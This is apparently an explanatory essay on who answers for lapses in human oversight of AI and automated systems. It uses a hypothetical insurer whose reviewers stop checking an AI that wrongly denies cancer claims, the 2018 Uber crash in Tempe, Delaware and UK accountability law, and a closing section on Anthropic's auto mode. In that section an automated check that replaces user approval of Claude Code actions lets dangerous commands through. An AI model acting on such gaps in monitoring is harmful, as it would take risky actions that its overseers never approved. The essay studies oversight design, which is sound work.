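No organization can promise to overlook everything. Under what safety specialists call a just culture, managers respond according to the kind of conduct and not to how much harm it caused. A common version, associated with the American engineer and lawyer David Marx, separates three kinds:

- **Human error:** a reviewer reads the doctor's notes but mistakes one drug for another. The manager supports the reviewer and looks for ways to make the mistake less likely.
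- **At-risk behaviour:** a reviewer skips the notes because it saves time and has never caused trouble. The manager coaches the reviewer and removes whatever rewards the shortcut.
- **Recklessness:** a reviewer who has just learned that the AI is wrongly denying cancer claims accepts 30 of them unread in order to leave early. The manager disciplines the reviewer.

Oversight drift is almost entirely at-risk behaviour, because people no longer see the shortcut as a risk. Whether behaviour is at-risk or reckless depends on what the person knew, so the classification can change during the year. The director's lack of interest in missed errors during the spring might call for coaching, but filing the report of 3 September without acting on it comes much closer to recklessness.

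One popular way of deciding whether someone deserves blame works badly when everyone has drifted. The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, in which investigators consider whether a similar colleague in the same circumstances might have done the same thing. By December, any of the other 19 reviewers would probably have accepted the cancer denial too. Singling out reviewer 14 would therefore be unfair, but the same test would excuse all 20 reviewers. The next step is to ask who could have changed the circumstances they shared.

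It also matters who applies these categories. The director has an interest in finding a reviewer reckless, because that finding would draw attention away from the workload. A panel that includes working reviewers and someone from outside the company would be more credible.

### Separate channels

The office could separate confidential reports from the evidence it uses to hold people responsible. Someone outside the claims department would receive the reports, remove names and claim numbers, and send the director a monthly summary. Investigators could use the log, the audits and the director's responses, but not the original reports. As in the airlines' cockpit audits, anonymity would cover the people who describe the problem but not those who receive the findings.

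Suppose four reviewers report in July that they no longer open the doctor's notes because the queue is too long. The director receives the summary on 3 August and does nothing. The following April, an investigator can't learn who the four were, but can show that the director knew about the shortcut and its cause seven months before the cancer denial. The promise of confidentiality makes it easier to trace responsibility to the director, because without it the reviewers might have kept quiet.

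Separation works less well in a team of 20, where a report about a cancer claim on a Tuesday afternoon may identify its author even without a name. One breach of confidence could stop people from reporting for years. People also need to know in advance the limits of the promise of confidentiality. A court may order the insurer to hand over the reports, and if a patient is still going without treatment, the office has to correct the claim even if doing so reveals who wrote the report.

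The conflict is hardest to avoid for team leaders and managers, who make mistakes themselves and also receive warnings about other people's. A team leader who reports having left batch acceptance on since the holidays gives the office valuable information but also admits a lapse. The office could excuse the leader for the months before the report, provided the leader did not know the danger, but not for any time after it. This gives the leader a reason to report early, and the office can still hold responsible anyone who leaves the setting on after that date.

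## From a warning to a person who must answer for it

A claims director may learn from confidential staff reports that reviewers have stopped opening the doctor's notes. The director can put the reports aside and wait for more reliable figures if nobody has said how bad the figures must be to require action, when the director must reply, or what happens without a reply. If the organization settles these points beforehand, the director has to decide how to respond to the warning.

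### Four steps from a signal to a choice

The claims office could write this rule in January, while reviewers still catch 80% of errors:

1. If reviewers catch fewer than 70 of a month's 100 planted errors, the software sends an alert.
2. The alert goes to the claims director by name, or to a named deputy if the director is away.
3. The director confirms within two working days that they have read it. Otherwise the software sends it to the chief executive.
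4. Within ten working days, the director signs one of three entries: repair the checking, suspend the AI for some or all claims, or accept the risk until a stated date.

The office should set the threshold in January, because a director who sees a score of 69 in May with no threshold in place can usually find a reason to accept it. Reviewers who still catch 80% of errors would set off the alert in fewer than 1% of months. If checking declines evenly to 40% by December, there is about a 93% chance of an alert by the time May's results are in, about three months before the report of 3 September.

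Accepting the risk can be reasonable, but the entry should describe it in terms of patients. At a detection rate of 69%, reviewers miss 62 of the 200 monthly errors, up from 40 in January. The director would therefore sign for "22 more wrong decisions a month, until 31 July". The entry needs an end date because repeatedly accepting risks became routine at NASA before the Challenger accident.

The rule must also cover a director who signs nothing. If the AI keeps running as before, the director faces no consequences for not signing. If the software stops showing recommendations for cancer claims after the tenth day, someone has to restart it and sign for that decision.

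### Where the chain breaks

The person who receives the alert may not have the authority to act on it. A manager who can send reminders but can't reduce the workload or switch off the AI can only pass on the warning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar distinction between an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, and an effective gate, where a rejection stops the work. The claims office can test whether it has an effective gate by suspending the AI for an hour and checking whether the recommendations stop.

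The time allowed for a response also has to match the danger. Ten working days is enough to decide how many claims each reviewer should handle. It is far too long if a new version of the AI is wrongly denying cancer treatment, because the denial letters go out at six every evening. That alert should go to someone who is on duty that day and can hold the letters.

The director will start to ignore alarms if there are too many. The monthly flags on planted errors, the individual override charts and the comparisons between reviewers would together produce about 30 false alarms a year with the less accurate AI described earlier. Team leaders can look into the alarms from these three checks. The director should receive only the office-wide alert, which would go off by mistake about once in 14 years.

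Finally, the alert may go to a committee. Suppose seven people receive it and the minutes record only that "the committee noted the report". An investigator can establish what all seven knew and when, but not which of them was supposed to act, and each can say they expected someone else to. The committee can still advise, as long as one person signs the decision.

### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

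The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. With AI, developers and suppliers contribute too. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) describes how fragmented institutions make it unclear who has authority and who has responsibility. It concludes that at least one person must have both decisive control and an informed understanding of the outcomes. This requirement is close to the tracing condition.

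The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way operators often take the blame in such cases. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that an operator who absorbs the blame likewise protects the technology and the company behind it.

An operator in a moral crumple zone can do something seriously wrong and still take blame that belongs partly to others, as happened after a fatal crash in Arizona.

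### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

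The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as other things including a bicycle, and discarded her earlier positions each time it changed the classification. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it never predicted her path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for a second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take control. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the two radar systems might have interfered with each other.

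The design therefore relied on Vasquez, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. But the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

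Six months earlier, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to make notes on a laptop. In September and October 2017, after fitting a tablet that made note-taking easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators this was an operational decision that let it run more cars. The driver now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a colleague who might have seen Herzberg, or whose presence might have discouraged Vasquez from watching a show.

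Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Company policy prescribed dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. It recorded a check only if the video showed a violation, so nobody can tell how many videos supervisors checked to find the 18. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash.

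Some executives had received a broader warning. On 13 March, five days before the crash, an operations manager, Robbie Miller, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, other executives and lawyers (Fortune, 2018). Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also complained that the company had not properly investigated near misses and that operators behaved poorly and lacked training, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*.

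### One conviction

The NTSB voted 3–0 that the probable cause of the collision was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

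Visual Expert, a website on human factors, criticizes the NTSB for treating the operator's failure as the cause and the company's failures as mere contributions. The criticism is fair about public blame, because most people will remember the probable cause. But the NTSB's job is to prevent accidents, not to assign legal fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

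The local prosecutor had previously worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so a prosecutor from another county decided whether to charge the company. Polk (2019) concluded in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and charged nobody else. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

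The four tests for a decision point give a broader picture:

| Event | Date | Control | Notice | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez streams a show while monitoring the car, 18 March | Yes | Yes, over her own attention | Yes, she knew she was looking away | Yes |
| Supervisors don't check her videos, October to March | No, since no check was due on any particular day | Over checks and discipline | Partly, since other operators had used phones | Only if earlier videos would have shown a problem |
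| Managers remove the second operator, autumn 2017 | Yes | Yes | Unclear, since some phone violations may have come later | Yes |
| Executives receive Miller's email, 13 March | Yes | Yes, they could halt testing | Yes, about near misses and operators, though not about Vasquez | Depends on what they should have done within five days |

Vasquez passes all four tests. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and complacency may explain why streaming a show seemed safe to her. But starting a show is a deliberate act, unlike the gradual loss of attention in the claims office.

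The case against the executives depends on what a reasonable person would have done after reading the email. Halting all tests would have prevented the crash, but ordering a review to report within a month would not have. An investigator therefore has to decide whether the damaged cars and ignored near misses required halting the tests. A rule written beforehand would have made that decision much easier.

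Removing the second operator had the clearest effect on safety. If Uber had required a named manager to sign for the change on a form that showed how many phone violations had occurred and how many videos had been checked, that signature could have passed all four tests. Uber's unit had over 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also did that job, but had no experience in safety management. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again and installed cameras that warn an operator who looks away and send a report to a supervisor.

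### The duty of oversight in Delaware

People can also be held responsible outside criminal law. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where the courts require directors, the members of a company's board, to oversee the company. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that keeps them informed. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up such a system, or if they have one but consciously fail to monitor it. Ignoring warnings of serious trouble ("red flags") can be evidence of a conscious failure to monitor.

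*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety reports. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit to proceed because food safety was central to the business and the board had allegedly made no effort to monitor it.

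In the *Boeing* case (2021), the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular way of monitoring aircraft safety and treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of a red flag. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that senior officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

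A health insurer's board that has never asked how many AI errors reviewers catch resembles Blue Bell's. A board that is told reviewers catch 55% of errors and does nothing is closer to Boeing's alleged position after the first crash. But shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness, and a board with a poor reporting system may escape liability because it had some system. *Marchand* and *Boeing* were also rulings made before any trial, in which the judges took the allegations as true and let the claims proceed.

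Any money recovered in these suits goes to the company, not to the people it harmed. Since March 2025, Delaware has also largely limited shareholders to formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, when they inspect a company's records before suing. They would find it hard to uncover a warning that stopped in a manager's inbox.

### Senior managers in Britain

Britain's senior managers regime requires financial firms to decide in advance who must answer for what. It began with banks in 2016 and has covered insurers since 2018. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator must prove this failure but not bad faith.

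In 2018 TSB Bank moved to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system, but did not accuse him of knowing that it would fail. A claims director who never measures missed errors could face a similar charge.

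The regime would suit the claims office well, but it doesn't apply to hospitals, car makers or most software companies. Regulators have fined few senior managers under it. The government's plan to end formal certification applies to staff below this level, so senior managers would remain responsible. A statement of responsibilities can mislead if one executive holds the title while another controls the staffing budget.

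### What makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful

Senior managers who rely on human review need to know when it is meaningful. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Reviewers must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission to act on their judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available.

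Reviewer 14 had permission to override the cancer denial and enough time to read the file. But after spending 95 seconds on the AI's summary, the reviewer was neither well informed nor independent of the system.

This could change the patient's legal rights. Since February 2026, people in the UK have had safeguards when an organization makes a significant decision about them solely by automated processing of personal data. They can obtain information about the decision, make representations, have a person intervene and contest the result. These safeguards don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*). Drift could therefore make the claims office's decisions count as solely automated without anyone noticing.

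Something similar may already have happened in recruitment. The legal directory Chambers reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, spoke to 30 employers and found that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions without realizing it.

The committee also objected that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organizations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm, and it called for an AI bill and a new regulator. These are only recommendations. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

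### The incentive not to look

All of these arrangements can give a company a reason to avoid learning about problems, and its lawyers may advise against measuring the detection rate at all. Uber recorded only the video checks that found violations. Whatever the reason, this had a similar effect, because it left no figure for how common violations were.

Lawmakers could protect test results from use in court, as US law does with NTSB reports in damages cases. Companies would then have less to fear from testing, but an injured patient would lose the best evidence of what the director knew. A duty to monitor would instead give companies more to fear from not testing. Like the director's monthly sign-off, it makes a missing result a failure that can be traced to a responsible person and a date.

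British public law already contains a duty of this kind. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary had ordered a council to carry out a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select grammar school pupils in time, but had not established whether it could do so without the teachers' help. Lord Diplock held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq argues that officials who rely heavily on an AI's recommendations should likewise have to ask whether the system is suitable and reliable.

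But this duty is weak. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The duty binds public authorities, not private insurers, and its extension to the reliability of AI is only a proposal by Huq. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the existing standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because the more an authority relies on an AI, the more central information about that AI becomes to the decision.

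A duty to monitor removes the incentive not to look only if the penalty for skipping a test, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the expected cost of running it. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of revealing a decline that would cost the insurer £300,000 to repair, so running it has an expected cost of £150,000. If investigators examine one office in ten, the penalty for a missing result must exceed £1.5 million. If every office has to send its results to a regulator, a penalty of just over £150,000 is enough.

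This calculation ignores the harm to patients and any compensation the insurer would have to pay, both of which make testing more worthwhile. An office that already suspects a decline also has the most to gain from skipping the test, so regulators should collect results routinely and not wait for an accident.

An office could also comply with the duty by running an easy test. If it plants obvious errors, reviewers will catch 95 out of 100 and the director will have a reassuring record. To prevent this, someone outside the office needs to create the planted errors or re-review a sample of real claims.

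After a patient is harmed, an investigator still has to connect the harm to the missing test. If the office has kept its old files, auditors can re-review claims from August and estimate what the test would have shown. If it has deleted them, a court could presume that the missing result was bad unless the office showed otherwise. The judge applied a similar rule in *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), where a goldsmith refused to return a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. He told the jury to value the jewel as the finest of its kind unless the goldsmith produced it. This presumption might be unfair to an office that lost its records in a fire, so the office should be able to explain the gap.

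The duty could have helped at Uber's operation in Tempe, which had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. If each supervisor had watched 20 minutes of video a month for each of about 16 operators, the work would have taken about five hours a month. Four monthly checks would have been due on Vasquez between November and February, and each missed check could have been traced to a date and a named supervisor. If an operator streamed shows on one trip in three, a supervisor who checked four randomly chosen trips would have had an 80% chance of finding out. If supervisors had no time for the checks, the missed ones would have been evidence against whoever set their workload.

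### Anthropic's change of default

An organization can also decide openly that a human check is no longer worth keeping as the default. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans would run by default in auto mode, in which an automated check replaces the user's approval. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though some received a prompt with the option to switch.

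Like Uber when it moved to a single operator, Anthropic reduced human checking after introducing a new tool and expected to get more work done. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. But Anthropic had compared the old arrangement with the new one and published the results, while the NTSB found Uber's risk assessment inadequate.

The announcement shows when human approval stopped being the default, so nobody has to search through thousands of clicks for the moment when users stopped reading. It also shows that Anthropic, which controlled the default, made the change knowing that people often approve requests out of habit and that its automated check sometimes fails. The decision therefore passes the date, control and notice tests, at least for the company as a whole.

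It does much worse on the connection test. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. So when auto mode misses a dangerous command, there may be only about a one in 20 chance that manual approval would have stopped it. A careful engineer working on a live system would probably do better than the testers did, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to such systems.

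That advice moves some responsibility back to users. A developer who leaves auto mode on while changing a hospital's live database has ignored a published warning, but may never have read it. Anthropic's notice in the product is dated, but a user can dismiss it as automatically as an approval request. A company's administrators can set another default or turn auto mode off, and Anthropic has promised to notify administrators of its enterprise plan before auto mode becomes their default. If an administrator reads that notice, has the power to refuse and lets the change go ahead, the company can hold them responsible for that decision.

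Somebody also has to watch the automated check for decline. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user to approve actions manually again, and by then the user may have gone weeks without practice. Someone at Anthropic must decide how many dangerous commands the check may miss before the company improves it or restores manual approval. Anthropic named the people who wrote and contributed to its announcement, but not the person who approved the change or the person who would have to reverse it.
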